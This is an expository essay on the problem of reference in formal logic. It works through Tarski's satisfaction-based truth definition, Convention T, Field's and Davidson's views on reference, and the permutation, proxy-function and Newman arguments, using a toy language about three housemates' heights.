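# The problem of reference and the symbol grounding problem in formal systems

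## What is the problem of reference?

The problem of reference is the question of what makes a symbol stand for one thing rather than another. It belongs to the philosophy of language, and logicians face it whenever they ask what their formulas are about. For example, the string "Rab" could mean that Ann is taller than Bob, that 9 is greater than 4, or that Oslo is north of Rome. The string has the same letters in the same order in each case, so a computer program that processes it by its shape will process it the same way each time. If the string is about Ann and Bob, something besides its shape makes it so.

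Philosophers have proposed several candidates for what connects a string of letters to the thing it refers to, including the writer's intentions, the causal history of the letters, a community's conventions and the string's place in a larger theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reference describes the central question as by what mechanism names and similar terms refer, assuming that they do. It adds that some philosophers reject the search for a mechanism because they deny that reference is a substantive relation.

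It is easier to start with formal systems than with natural languages, because the designers of a formal system leave out the meanings that words in a natural language already have.

### Symbols without meanings

A formal system is a set of symbols with rules for forming and transforming strings of them by shape alone. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, introduced the idea through peg solitaire. The game starts with a peg in every hole except the centre one, and the only legal move is to jump a peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and remove the neighbour. Neither the colour or price of the pegs nor anything that happens off the board affects which moves are legal. Haugeland then described a second game, played with two baskets and 33 dominoes, which looks nothing like solitaire but is the same game because its positions and legal moves correspond to those of solitaire. He held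 that solitaire, algebra and formal logic are all equally meaningless when considered only as formal systems.

The University at Buffalo's *Syntax & Semantics of Formal Systems* lists four parts of a logical system: basic symbols, rules for combining them into longer strings, a chosen set of starting strings, and rules for deriving new strings from old ones. Syntax is the study of these relations among symbols. It does not involve truth, meaning or reference, which may be why Bertrand Russell defined mathematics as the subject "in which we never know what we are talking about".

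A toy language shows how this works. It has three names, a, b and c, and one relation symbol, R. It also has variables (x, y, z), brackets, and the usual logical signs: ¬ for "not", & for "and", → for "if … then", ∀ for "for all" and ∃ for "there is". R followed by two names or variables is a formula. Putting ¬, or ∀ or ∃ with a variable, in front of a formula gives another formula, as does joining two formulas with & or → inside brackets. A formula is a sentence if each variable in it is governed by a ∀ or ∃. By these rules "Rab" is a sentence, while "aRb" and "Ra" are not formulas.

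Now suppose the system starts from three sentences:

1. Rab
2. Rbc
3. ∀x∀y∀z((Rxy & Ryz) → Rxz)

One rule allows removing the ∀ signs from sentence 3 and replacing x, y and z with names. Choosing a, b and c gives ((Rab & Rbc) → Rac). Another rule allows joining sentences 1 and 2 into (Rab & Rbc). That string matches the part before the arrow letter for letter, so a last rule allows writing the part after the arrow, Rac. A clerk who did not know what any of the letters meant could carry out every step.

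A puzzle in the Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems*, adapted from Haugeland, tests whether a rich enough pattern of strings can show what the strings are about. A system uses the fourteen letters from a to n. Given "aka" it adds "ce", and given "cgmami" it adds "egj". Suppose each letter stands for a different one of the ten digits and four signs of arithmetic. There are over 87 billion ways to pair them. One pairing turns the strings into 7 + 7 with the answer 14, and 12 × 7 × 5 with the answer 420. Another, just as easy to write down, turns them into 0 + 0 with the answer 24, and 26 × 0 × 8 with the answer 469.

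Most people will prefer the reading that gives correct sums, and Haugeland thought they were right to, since a reading that yields only random falsehoods hardly makes sense of the symbols at all. But he also insisted that nothing in the tokens themselves makes one reading better than another. The good reading is better because it makes the letters fit the facts about numbers, and nobody can detect that fit by looking at the letters alone. Computer memory is an everyday example. In *Formal Systems and Machines*, Suber points out that the ones and zeros in a byte can code a number in base 2, and that this is just one interpretation among many. The byte 01000001 is 65 in base 2 and the letter A in ASCII, a standard code for text.

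### What an interpretation adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* introduces interpretations with the English sentence "He is killing all of them", which is neither true nor false until somebody specifies who "he" and "they" are. In the entry's example, "he" is a man called Alfonso Arblaster and "they" are the pigeons in his loft. In logic, an interpretation adds the same kind of information to a formal language. It consists of a domain, which is the collection of objects the language can talk about, and an assignment of referents to the symbols. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), the domain must contain at least one object. Each name is assigned one member of the domain, each one-place predicate (such as "is red") a set of members, and each two-place relation symbol a set of ordered pairs.

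For the toy language, let the domain be three people, Ann, Bob and Cal. The assignment is as follows.

| Symbol | Referent |
|---|---|
| a | Ann |
| b | Bob |
| c | Cal |
| R | the set of pairs ⟨Ann, Bob⟩, ⟨Bob, Cal⟩, ⟨Ann, Cal⟩ |

One can read R as "is taller than" in English, because Ann is the tallest of the three and Cal the shortest. That phrase is a convenience, however, and the interpretation itself contains the set of three pairs. The order inside each pair matters: the set contains ⟨Ann, Bob⟩ but not ⟨Bob, Ann⟩.

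Once an interpretation assigns the referents, every sentence of the language is either true or false under it. The logician Alfred Tarski developed the method for working out which. A sentence made of R and two names is true if the ordered pair of things named is in the set assigned to R. A sentence that starts with ¬ is true if the rest of it is false. An "and" sentence is true if both its parts are true, and an "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second is false. A sentence that starts with ∀x is true if what follows holds for every member of the domain, and one that starts with ∃x is true if what follows holds for at least one member.

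The sentence Rac is true because a refers to Ann, c refers to Cal, and the pair ⟨Ann, Cal⟩ is in the set assigned to R.

In English, the sentence ∀x∃y Rxy amounts to "everyone is taller than someone", where "everyone" covers the three people in the domain. It is true only if each of them comes first in at least one of the listed pairs. Ann comes first in ⟨Ann, Bob⟩ and Bob in ⟨Bob, Cal⟩, but the set contains none of ⟨Cal, Ann⟩, ⟨Cal, Bob⟩ and ⟨Cal, Cal⟩, so the sentence is false.

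Truth under an interpretation is truth in the ordinary sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on model theory explains, to call a sentence true in an interpretation is just to say that the sentence is true when interpreted that way.

Logicians call a set of sentences a theory, and an interpretation that makes all of them true a model of that theory. The three starting sentences above form a theory, and the three people with their heights are a model of it. Rab and Rbc are true by the table. The third sentence means that whenever R holds from one thing to a second and from the second to a third, it holds from the first to the third. This is true because the only such chain in the table runs from Ann through Bob to Cal, and ⟨Ann, Cal⟩ is also in the table. Rac, which the clerk derived, therefore had to be true, because the rules lead from true sentences only to true sentences.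 The same guarantee holds if a, b and c name the numbers 9, 4 and 1 and R means "greater than".

A language can have many interpretations, and the intended interpretation is the one its users normally take themselves to mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence* illustrates this with a small formal language about a family, the McKeons. On the intended interpretation, "OlderThan(beth, matt)" is true because Beth is older than Matt. The article then keeps the same symbols but changes the domain to the natural numbers. Now "beth" refers to 2, "matt" to 3, and "OlderThan" to the greater-than relation, so the sentence is false. "(Female(beth) & Male(beth))" is false of the family, but it is true of the numbers when "Female" is assigned to the even numbers and "Male" to the primes, because 2 is both even and prime.

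The article explains the intended interpretation as the one that represents the piece of the world "we intend" the language to be about. This fairly describes how logicians use the phrase, but it depends entirely on the users' intentions, and logic has no theory of what it is to intend something.

### Describing a language and using one

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard statement of what is missing here in *General Semantics* (1970), which set out to describe what meanings are and how the meanings of words combine into the meanings of sentences. Lewis began by rejecting the method, then popular among linguists, of explaining a sentence's meaning by translating it into a string of "semantic markers", a notation he called Markerese. He objected that a person could know the Markerese translation of an English sentence without knowing the conditions under which the sentence would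 be true. Translation into Latin might serve as well as translation into Markerese. Likewise, a stranger to the toy language who learns that "Rab" translates as "Sde" in some other notation has learned nothing about Ann. For Lewis, genuine semantics has to deal with the relations between symbols and things that are not symbols.

A table of referents leaves out part of what people ordinarily call meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Suppose that the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys. Then "has a heart" and "has a kidney" pick out the same set but differ in meaning, since someone can know that every animal with a heart has a heart without having any opinion about its kidneys. Lewis's remedy was to let the meaning of an expression fix its referent in every possible state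 of affairs, not only the actual one. If Cal had outgrown Bob, "taller than" would have picked out a different set of pairs. A function from possible circumstances to sets, which Lewis called an intension, records this. He did not think intensions were the whole of meaning either, because all tautologies share a single intension and it would be absurd to say that they all mean the same.

We can ask why R has a particular intension, just as we could have asked about the simple table. Lewis kept that question separate from the rest of his project. He distinguished between describing possible languages as abstract systems that associate symbols with aspects of the world and describing the psychological and social facts that make a particular one of those systems the language of a person or population. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics," he warned, and his paper is almost entirely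 about the abstract systems.

Suppose some housemates keep a height chart on the kitchen wall and write "Rab" on it. One abstract language pairs a with Ann, b with Bob and R with the taller-than relation. Another has the same strings but pairs a with 9, b with 4 and R with the greater-than relation. A logician can describe both languages completely and correctly, and both descriptions would still be true if the housemates had never been born. Nothing in either description makes its language the one the housemates use, so to find out which one they use, we have to look at the housemates.

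Philosophers now call the study of what a language's symbols mean semantics, and the study of which facts give them those meanings metasemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these to two jobs an anthropologist might do in a distant community. She could record its table manners, such as which actions count as rude, or she could ask what about the community makes it subject to those manners rather than others. The results of each job constrain the other, but even a perfect list of the manners would not explain why they apply to that community.

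Lewis's own metasemantic answer, given elsewhere, appeals to convention. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) reports his proposal that a population uses a language when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. Being truthful in a language means trying never to utter sentences that are not true in it. The housemates would be speaking the language of heights because they try to write "Rab" only if Ann is taller than Bob, and read one another's entries expecting the others to do the same. This is one proposal among several, and by starting from what people do, it takes a side in a continuing dispute. The question, as raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reference, is whether words refer to things because people use them to do so, or whether people can use them that way only because the words already refer.

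### Three questions about reference

Writers on reference have often run together three questions that call for different kinds of answer:

- What fixes a symbol's referent, so that "a" stands for Ann and not for Bob or the number 9?
- What makes a symbol's meaning belong to the system that uses the symbol, and not only to the people who read it?
- What makes two users' referents the same, so that when both of them write "a" they are writing about one person?

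Tarski's method already raises the question of what fixes a referent, because it needs an interpretation before it can produce any truth value. The question of whose meaning a symbol carries lies behind what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. The Open University's text separates the two questions with an example. A weather-forecasting program stores a number in a computer's memory, and for the people who built the program, that number stands for the air pressure at a certain spot on the Earth. The number's referent can be clear, but the machine handles the number as a bare token, and its meaning comes from people.

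Whether two speakers refer to the same thing depends on coordination between them, which can fail even when each has a definite referent in mind. Suppose two housemates write "a" on a shared chart to refer to Ann, but one means the Ann who lives upstairs and the other means the Ann who moved out in the spring. Each knows whom they mean, but they will misread each other's entries.

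## What does Tarski's definition of truth leave unexplained?

The quantifiers, ∀ and ∃, make Tarski's method of getting from referents to truth values harder to define exactly than it looks. For example, if R means "is taller than", the sentence ∃x¬∃y Ryx means that there is someone nobody is taller than. Its truth should depend on the part after ∃x, but that part, ¬∃y Ryx, means "nobody is taller than x", which is neither true nor false until x stands for somebody.

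Tarski therefore first defined a more general relation, satisfaction, which holds between a formula and an assignment of objects to the variables. He then defined truth as a special case of satisfaction.

### Satisfaction by a sequence

The domain in the earlier interpretation contains Ann, Bob and Cal, listed from tallest to shortest. A sequence is a list of members of the domain, one for each variable. The sequence ⟨Ann, Bob, Bob⟩ assigns Ann to x and Bob to both y and z. With three variables and three people, there are 27 sequences. Logicians usually allow infinitely many variables, which makes each sequence infinitely long, but the method is the same.

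Moore (2022), in *Metasemantics, Moderate Inflationism, and Correspondence Truth*, sets out the clauses for a standard logical language. For the toy language they come to this:

1. A variable stands for whatever object occupies its place in the sequence. A name stands for its referent, whichever sequence we are using.
2. A sequence satisfies R followed by two names or variables if the pair of things they stand for, in that order, is in R's set.
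3. The rules for ¬, & and → stay as they were for sentences, with satisfaction in place of truth: a sequence satisfies ¬F, for instance, if it does not satisfy F.
4. A sequence satisfies ∀xF if every sequence that differs from it at most in the x place satisfies F. It satisfies ∃xF if at least one such sequence satisfies F. The same goes for y and z.
5. A sentence is true if every sequence satisfies it.

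We can apply the clauses to ∃x¬∃y Ryx, starting with the sequence ⟨Ann, Bob, Cal⟩. This sequence does not satisfy Ryx, because ⟨Bob, Ann⟩ is not in R's set. Changing the y place to Ann or to Cal gives ⟨Ann, Ann⟩ and ⟨Cal, Ann⟩, which are not in the set either. So the sequence does not satisfy ∃y Ryx, and therefore it satisfies ¬∃y Ryx. The same holds for any sequence with Ann in the x place. Changing the x place to Ann turns each of the 27 sequences into one of these, so all 27 satisfy ∃x¬∃y Ryx, and the sentence is true. By contrast, nine sequences satisfy the formula Rxy and 18 do not. Rxy is not a sentence and has no truth value.

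These clauses explain satisfaction for long formulas in terms of satisfaction for shorter ones, which may look circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* (2001) describes a way to remove the apparent circularity. It defines a satisfaction relation as any pairing of sequences with formulas that obeys all the clauses. Logicians can prove that there is exactly one. "This sequence satisfies F" then means that some satisfaction relation pairs the sequence with F.

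### Convention T

Tarski also wanted a test for whether a definition of truth is a good one. The test uses sentences of the form "X is true if, and only if, p", where X is a name for some sentence and p is that same sentence, or a translation of it into the language of the definition. A stock example is:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

In the equivalence "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", the left side mentions a German sentence, and the right side uses English to talk about snow. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, Tarski (1944) called a definition of truth adequate if all equivalences of this kind follow from it, a requirement known as Convention T.

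The clauses above pass the test if we correctly specify what the names refer to and what the predicates apply to. Let "a" refer to Ann and "b" to Bob, and let R apply to a pair just when its first member is taller than its second. By clause 2, a sequence satisfies "Rab" if and only if Ann is taller than Bob. The formula has no variables, so if one sequence satisfies it, they all do. By clause 5, then, "Rab" is true if and only if Ann is taller than Bob. These few clauses yield an equivalence like this for each of the infinitely many sentences of the language.

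Tarski gave the definition in a metalanguage, the language used to describe the language under study. He had to, because a language that can say which of its own sentences are true can also express "this sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it is false.

Convention T depends on translation, and therefore on meaning. Suppose that Ann is taller than Bob. Then both halves of "'Rab' is true if and only if 9 is greater than 4" have the same truth value, but the sentence is useless as an account of the height chart because "9 is greater than 4" does not translate "Rab". Gasparri (2014), in *Lexical Meaning in Truth-Conditional Semantics*, gives a similar example, "Schnee ist weiss is true iff grass is green", and points out that Tarski could exclude it only because he took the notion of translation for granted. A logician who applies Convention T to the chart must already know that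 the chart is about heights.

### Where each definition takes in reference

Tarski published his first definition in 1933, and nearly all the languages he considered in that paper were what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls fully interpreted: their sentences already had meanings that made them true or false. He kept words like "denote" and "mean" out of the definition. For each expression of the language under study, he used a counterpart in the metalanguage. If a predicate R means "is taller than", its clause would contain those English words and would not mention R's referring to anything. Reference comes in when somebody chooses "is taller than" as the counterpart of R.

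Tarski made one exception in the 1933 paper. He considered a language about the subclasses of some class A and let A vary, so that one sentence could have several interpretations. He was reluctant to call such a sentence "true", so he used "correct in the domain A" instead and kept "true" for the case in which A contained all individuals.

By the late 1940s logicians wanted to vary the interpretation routinely. Mathematicians use the sign + for different operations in different systems, and they needed a way to discuss one sentence across all of them. In 1956 Tarski and his colleague Robert Vaught published a definition of truth in a structure, or interpretation, and today's version is based on it. Under this definition a sentence is true or false only in a given interpretation. It can be true in one and false in another, much as "n is even" is true for some values of n and false for others.

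The domain can also vary from one interpretation to another. Let R mean "greater than" and let the domain contain only 9, 4 and 1. Then ∃x¬∃y Ryx is true, because nothing in the domain is greater than 9. If we extend the domain to all the natural numbers, the sentence becomes false, because there is no greatest natural number. The truth value changes even though a, b and c keep their referents and R still means "greater than".

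A logician who uses the 1933 definition has to supply a translation, and one who uses the 1956 definition has to supply an interpretation. The theory specifies only what kind of referent each symbol needs. As Gasparri observes, we can tell from the grammar of "cat" that the word will pick out a set of things in the domain, but not that the set should be the set of cats.

### A list of names and a list of valences

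The best-known objection to Tarski's definition comes from Field (1972). In *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, he argued that Tarski had reduced truth to primitive denotation, which covers the relation of a name to its bearer and of a predicate to the things it applies to, but had not explained primitive denotation itself. In Field's view, many philosophers had misjudged Tarski's work. In the early 1930s they had thought that truth and reference had no place in a scientific view of the world, and Tarski persuaded them otherwise because he seemed to have defined truth without using any semantic terms.

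Field compared two versions of Tarski's definition. The first uses the word "denotes": a name denotes, relative to any sequence, what it denotes. The second avoids the word by translating each name, giving Germany for "Deutschland", France for "Frankreich", and so on. Tarski preferred the second version, which has no semantic words. But Field showed that Tarski's full theory is logically equivalent to the first version plus lists that pair names and predicates with the things they stand for. Anything the full theory achieves beyond reducing truth to reference must therefore come from the lists.

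Field thought the lists achieved nothing of philosophical interest, and he argued for this with a comparison from chemistry. The valence of an element is a whole number that represents how it combines with other elements. A chemist in the late nineteenth century could have "defined" valence with a list: potassium has valence +1, sulphur has valence −2, and so on. Every entry might be right. But nobody would have learned what it is about potassium that gives it a valence of +1, and chemists did not settle for this. Early in the twentieth century scientists explained valence through the structure of atoms. (Field conceded that the explanation holds only approximately, and he allowed that an approximate account of reference might do too.)

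The comparison also shows what Field admired in Tarski. Chemists assign valences to certain stable groups of atoms as well as to single elements, and a group's valence depends on the valences of its elements and how they fit together. Rules for calculating a group's valence would be useful even if valence itself remained unexplained. Tarski's clauses for ¬, & and the quantifiers are like those rules.

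One of Field's examples suggests that even a complete and correct list may not be good enough. Given Tarski's list for German names, "Smith used a proper name to denote Germany" becomes equivalent to "Smith uttered 'Deutschland'", a condition that a parrot could meet. Field also noted that the lists run into trouble with suppositions such as "if 'Germany' had been used to denote France". If the housemates with the height chart had agreed to write "a" for Bob, then "a" would have referred to Bob. Any account of reference should have this consequence, but a list that pairs "a" with Ann does so whatever the housemates agree.

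Field wanted to replace the lists with a physical account. He accepted physicalism, the doctrine that physical facts can in principle explain all facts, including those of chemistry, biology and psychology. Tarski had appealed to the same doctrine, warning that semantics would be hard to reconcile with it if nobody could define the semantic concepts. Field thought this left three options: explain denotation in non-semantic terms, stop using the notion, or abandon physicalism. He hoped for an explanation and thought that the new causal theories of Saul Kripke and others, which trace a name back through its users to its bearer, had suggested part of one.

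Readers who do not share Field's physicalism can ignore this demand and still accept his criticism of the lists. The housemates example assumes only that what "a" refers to depends in some way on the people who write it.

### Does reference need an explanation?

One reply is that Tarski never set out to explain reference. Moore stresses that the designer of an artificial language can stipulate what each name refers to, which leaves nothing more to explain about how the names got their referents. We should expect a list for such a language. Field's objection applies to languages that people speak, where reference must depend on how they use their words.

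This is a good defence of the definition but a weaker one of Tarski. Field pointed out that Tarski was dealing with languages mathematicians had been using for years, and that he claimed to have "completely solved" the problem of putting semantics on a scientific basis. Scholars dispute whether Tarski meant the same thing by physicalism as Field did.

Stipulation also doesn't explain how words come to have referents in the first place. Someone who announces "let 'a' refer to Ann" succeeds only if "Ann" already refers to Ann. Echeverri, in *Explaining Reference*, discusses the axiom "'Hesperus' stands for Hesperus", where Hesperus is the planet Venus as seen in the evening. Following the philosopher Michael Dummett, he notes that a person who understands quotation marks could accept the axiom yet be unable to use the name or find Venus in the sky. Pruss (2009) raises the related problem that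 we cannot know how to fill in the list for a new language unless we already have the concept of a predicate's applying to something.

Donald Davidson gave a more radical reply. He proposed to use a theory like Tarski's as a theory of meaning for natural languages. Tarski had relied on translation to define truth, but Davidson took truth for granted and hoped to recover meaning from it. In *Reality Without Reference* (1977) he described a dilemma. Explaining truth seems to require explaining reference first, yet the evidence for any theory of a language comes from what its speakers do with whole sentences. He concluded that reference is a theoretical construct whose only role is in a theory of truth.

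Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, explains how this would work with the sentence "Asa runs". An interpreter who does not know the language observes that its speakers hold "Asa runs" true when Asa runs, and not otherwise. She then looks for a theory that implies that "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs. The theory may contain the axiom that "Asa" refers to Asa, but she checks that axiom only by checking what it implies about whole sentences.

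Giving each word its own axiom makes the theory shorter. Williams points out that a language with ten names and ten one-place predicates has a hundred simple sentences, which would need a hundred axioms if the theory dealt with each sentence separately, but only twenty if it had one for each word. Word-by-word axioms also match how people learn. Somebody who forgets what "Asa" refers to stops understanding ten sentences at once, and somebody who learns a new name can understand ten more. Once the language has quantifiers, the theory needs some relation between words and things, because a runner who has no name can make "something runs" true.

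For Davidson, the theory cannot do without reference, but the only test of how it assigns referents is whether it gives the right truth conditions for sentences. He accepted that more than one way of pairing words with objects would therefore work equally well, which logicians can prove by reshuffling the referents. He also agreed that Field's programme would succeed if someone could reduce reference to non-semantic relations, but he doubted that anyone could. Williams has some sympathy with this doubt. It is hard enough to find a credible account for the names of ordinary objects, and a reduction would also have to cover words for unobservable and abstract things, as well as words like "every" and "quickly".

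Hoffmann, in *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, objects that Davidson's conclusion does not follow from his premise. Even if words have meaning only through their role in sentences, reference could still be a real relation that explains other things and has its own explanation. Similarly, physicists use atoms to explain the behaviour of larger bodies, and explain atoms in terms of smaller particles. The objection seems logically right to me, though it does not show that anybody has found the explanation of reference.

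Hoffmann also reports that Field later dropped the objection, when he became a deflationist about truth. Deflationists hold, roughly, that equivalences like the one about snow cover all there is to know about truth, so they do not expect a substantial theory of reference to underlie truth.

Field (1972) and Davidson both looked outside Tarski's definition for what connects a language to the world. Field sought physical relations between individual words and things, while Davidson examined the circumstances in which speakers hold whole sentences true. Tarski's clauses are compatible with either approach because they apply only after the symbols have referents. Once "a" refers to Ann, "b" to Bob and R to the taller-than relation, the clauses determine whether "Rab" is true, but they don't explain how the housemates gave the symbols those referents.

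## Why can many interpretations make the same sentences true?

Davidson accepted that more than one way of pairing words with objects would work equally well in a theory of truth. The proof starts with any interpretation and builds another from it that gives words different referents but keeps the truth value of every sentence the same.

### Rearranging the referents

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal are sitting at a round table, with Bob on Ann's left, Cal on Bob's left and Ann on Cal's left. We can build a new interpretation of the toy language by replacing each person with the one on their left. We replace the person each name refers to and both members of every pair in R's set.

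| Symbol | Old referent | New referent |
|---|---|---|
| a | Ann | Bob |
| b | Bob | Cal |
| c | Cal | Ann |
| R | ⟨Ann, Bob⟩, ⟨Bob, Cal⟩, ⟨Ann, Cal⟩ | ⟨Bob, Cal⟩, ⟨Cal, Ann⟩, ⟨Bob, Ann⟩ |

The sentence Rab is still true, because a now refers to Bob, b refers to Cal, and ⟨Bob, Cal⟩ is in the new set. Rba is still false, because ⟨Cal, Bob⟩ is not in the set. The sentence ∀x∃y Rxy was false before because no pair began with Cal, and it is still false because no pair now begins with Ann.

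R no longer means "is taller than", since the new set contains ⟨Cal, Ann⟩ and Cal is shorter than Ann. It now holds between two people when the person to the right of the first is taller than the person to the right of the second. This exactly makes up for the change in the names. If we had changed only the names, Rbc would have become false, because it would have meant that Cal is taller than Ann.

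The general proof works for any domain and any rearrangement of it. Let π be a function that sends each member of the domain to a member of the domain, so that every member has exactly one member sent to it. At the table, π sends each person to the neighbour on the left. Call the old interpretation I and the new one J. If a name refers to d under I, it refers to π(d) under J. The pair ⟨π(d), π(e)⟩ is in R's set under J exactly when ⟨d, e⟩ is in R's set under I. For any sequence s, let πs be the sequence we get by applying π to the member in each place. If s is ⟨Ann, Bob, Bob⟩, then πs is ⟨Bob, Cal, Cal⟩.

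We can prove by induction that s satisfies a formula under I if and only if πs satisfies the same formula under J. We show that this holds for the shortest formulas, and then that it holds for a longer formula whenever it holds for the parts.

1. Take R followed by two names or variables, and suppose they stand for d and e under I and s. Then they stand for π(d) and π(e) under J and πs. We built J so that ⟨π(d), π(e)⟩ is in the new set exactly when ⟨d, e⟩ is in the old one, so the claim holds.
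2. Suppose the claim holds for F. Then s fails to satisfy F under I exactly when πs fails to satisfy F under J, so the claim holds for ¬F. It also carries over to formulas made with & and →, because whether a sequence satisfies one of these depends only on whether it satisfies the two parts.
3. Suppose the claim holds for F, and s satisfies ∃xF under I. Then some sequence t, which differs from s at most in the x place, satisfies F under I. It follows that πt satisfies F under J. Since πt differs from πs at most in the x place, πs satisfies ∃xF under J.
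4. For the other direction, suppose πs satisfies ∃xF under J. Then some sequence u, which differs from πs at most in the x place, satisfies F under J. Because π leaves no member out, the object in u's x place is π(d) for some d. Putting d in the x place of s gives a sequence t for which πt is u. So t satisfies F under I, and s satisfies ∃xF under I.
5. ∀xF is equivalent to ¬∃x¬F, so the earlier steps cover it. The same goes for y and z.

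A sentence is true if every sequence satisfies it, and every sequence is πs for some s. So a sentence is true under I if and only if it is true under J.

It would be hard to escape this result by rejecting some contentious piece of mathematics, because Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, proves it in a very weak set theory that does not assume any infinite sets. A rearrangement can change what a word like "cat" refers to, but Sher, in *The model-theoretic argument*, points out that the logical vocabulary keeps its meaning. For example, if we add the sign = for "is the same thing as" to the toy language, its set contains each person paired with themselves, both before and after everyone moves one place to the left.

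### Replacing the objects

The proof also works if π maps to a different domain, as long as the new domain has the same number of objects. Let π send Ann to 9, Bob to 4 and Cal to 1. R's set becomes ⟨9, 4⟩, ⟨4, 1⟩ and ⟨9, 1⟩, which is the greater-than relation on those numbers. We could also send Ann to 4, Bob to 1 and Cal to 9. R's set would then be ⟨4, 1⟩, ⟨1, 9⟩ and ⟨4, 9⟩, a relation nobody has a word for, and the same sentences would still be true. Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, call this method the Push-Through Construction. It always produces an interpretation isomorphic to the original, which means that we can pair the objects of the two interpretations one to one so that every named object, property and relation matches.

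The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with quite natural unintended readings. A theory consists of three sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not. A four-year-old mixes up the names and takes "Bolt" to refer to Gatlin, "Powell" to Bolt and "Gatlin" to Powell. She also thinks "is Jamaican" describes whoever is in the outside or middle lane, where Gatlin and Bolt are standing. All three sentences are true on her reading. They are also true if the names refer to 3, 5 and 4 in that order and "is Jamaican" means "is odd".

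The child's reading and the numerical reading are wrong in different ways. The child is still talking about the three sprinters, but she matches the words to them incorrectly. On the numerical reading, the theory is about numbers instead of sprinters. The truth of the sentences therefore doesn't determine which objects the theory is about or, even once the objects are fixed, how the symbols apply to them.

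Mathematicians often do not care which objects they are talking about. Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann each found a way to treat the natural numbers as sets. Both start with the empty set as 0. For Zermelo, each later number is the set whose only member is the number before it, while for von Neumann, each number is the set of all smaller numbers. So 1 is a member of 3 in von Neumann's version but not in Zermelo's. The two versions still agree on all of arithmetic. Button and Walsh report that the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that only how numbers relate to one another as members of a progression matters for arithmetic.

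This makes it hard to say what the numeral "27" refers to. Stewart Shapiro, another philosopher of mathematics, proposed that it refers to a place in an abstract structure, which exists whether or not any objects occupy its places. Button and Walsh reply that the place is one abstract object among many, and it is unclear why "27" should refer to that one rather than another.

### Quine's proxy functions

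Quine put the function π to philosophical use and called it a proxy function. In a 1964 essay, included in *The Ways of Paradox and Other Essays*, he asked when we can replace one kind of object with another and stop believing in the first kind. Suppose a theory treats temperatures, such as 20°C, as objects. We can replace each temperature with a number, and replace "the temperature of x is 20°C" with "the temperature in degrees Celsius of x is 20". The proxy function assigns a new object to each old one. Quine did not require it to be one-to-one at this stage, so that 20 could stand in for both 20°C and 20 metres.

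Later he did require this, and he used proxy functions to argue that our evidence doesn't determine what words refer to. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, explains the argument with a function that sends London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon, the moon to London, and everything else to itself. On the new interpretation, "London" refers to Everest, and "is foggy" applies to a thing if the function sends something foggy to it. The function sends London to Everest, so "London is foggy" is still true if and only if London is foggy.

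Quine believed that we have two kinds of evidence about what people mean: the circumstances in which they accept or reject whole sentences, and the logical connections they recognise between sentences. He held that a proxy function changes neither. A field linguist who had collected all the evidence would therefore have no reason to prefer London to Everest as the referent.

Reynolds objects that the evidence does distinguish the two interpretations. The new reading of "London is foggy", spelled out, is "the proxy of London is such that what the function sends to it is foggy". If London's proxy is Everest, someone who came to believe that Everest did not exist would still accept that London is foggy but would reject the spelled-out version, since they would think that London had no proxy. Quine could avoid this example by defining the function so that London's proxy is Everest if Everest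 exists and London otherwise. Reynolds replies that the two sentences would still differ in their logical connections, because only the spelled-out one implies that London has a proxy.

This is a fair criticism of Quine's claim that all the evidence stays the same, but it gives us no reason to think that "London" refers to London. Reynolds concedes that the spelled-out sentence would have the extra implication even if the function mapped each thing to itself, leaving the usual referents in place. He concludes that Quine needs to separate evidence about the translation of sentences from evidence about the reference of words, which is awkward for Quine because he thinks that evidence bears only on whole sentences.

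### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman had used the same construction decades earlier against Bertrand Russell. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell held that we know only the structure of the world outside our perceptions. On this view, we know that events are related in a certain pattern, but not what the events or relations are like in themselves.

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, first made the idea of structure precise. We can represent a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. The dots and lines have the same structure as the people and their acquaintanceships, even though dots are nothing like people. If there are four people and each knows exactly two of the others, the lines form a ring.

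We can pair any four things, such as a spoon, a cathedral, the moon and the number 7, with the four people, and relate the things in the same way that acquaintance relates the people. The resulting set of pairs is a relation by Russell's own definition, and it arranges the four things in a ring. So if we already know that there are four things, we learn nothing new when we're told that some relation or other arranges them in a ring. Newman concluded that if we know only structure, we know nothing about the world that isn't a matter of logic, except perhaps how many things it contains.

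To apply this to the toy theory, we add the sentence ∀x¬Rxx, which on the intended interpretation means that nobody is taller than themselves. Suppose I tell you that some things, and some relation between them, make all four sentences true when a, b and c refer to those things and R to that relation. You learn only that there are at least three things, because the sentences require a, b and c to refer to three different things, and any three things would do. You would learn much more if I told you that the relation was "is taller than" and the things were your housemates.

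One could object that a relation made by listing pairs is not a real one, and that Russell was talking about real relations. Newman replied that if we know at least one structure that the events have, we can use it to give each event a name. Suppose there are four events and we name them a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links a to each of the others but links none of the others together. It is more than a list of pairs, and we can invent similar relations to produce any structure we like. Russell would have to claim that the relation he had in mind was important and that these were trivial, but we cannot compare the importance of two relations if we know only which things they hold between.

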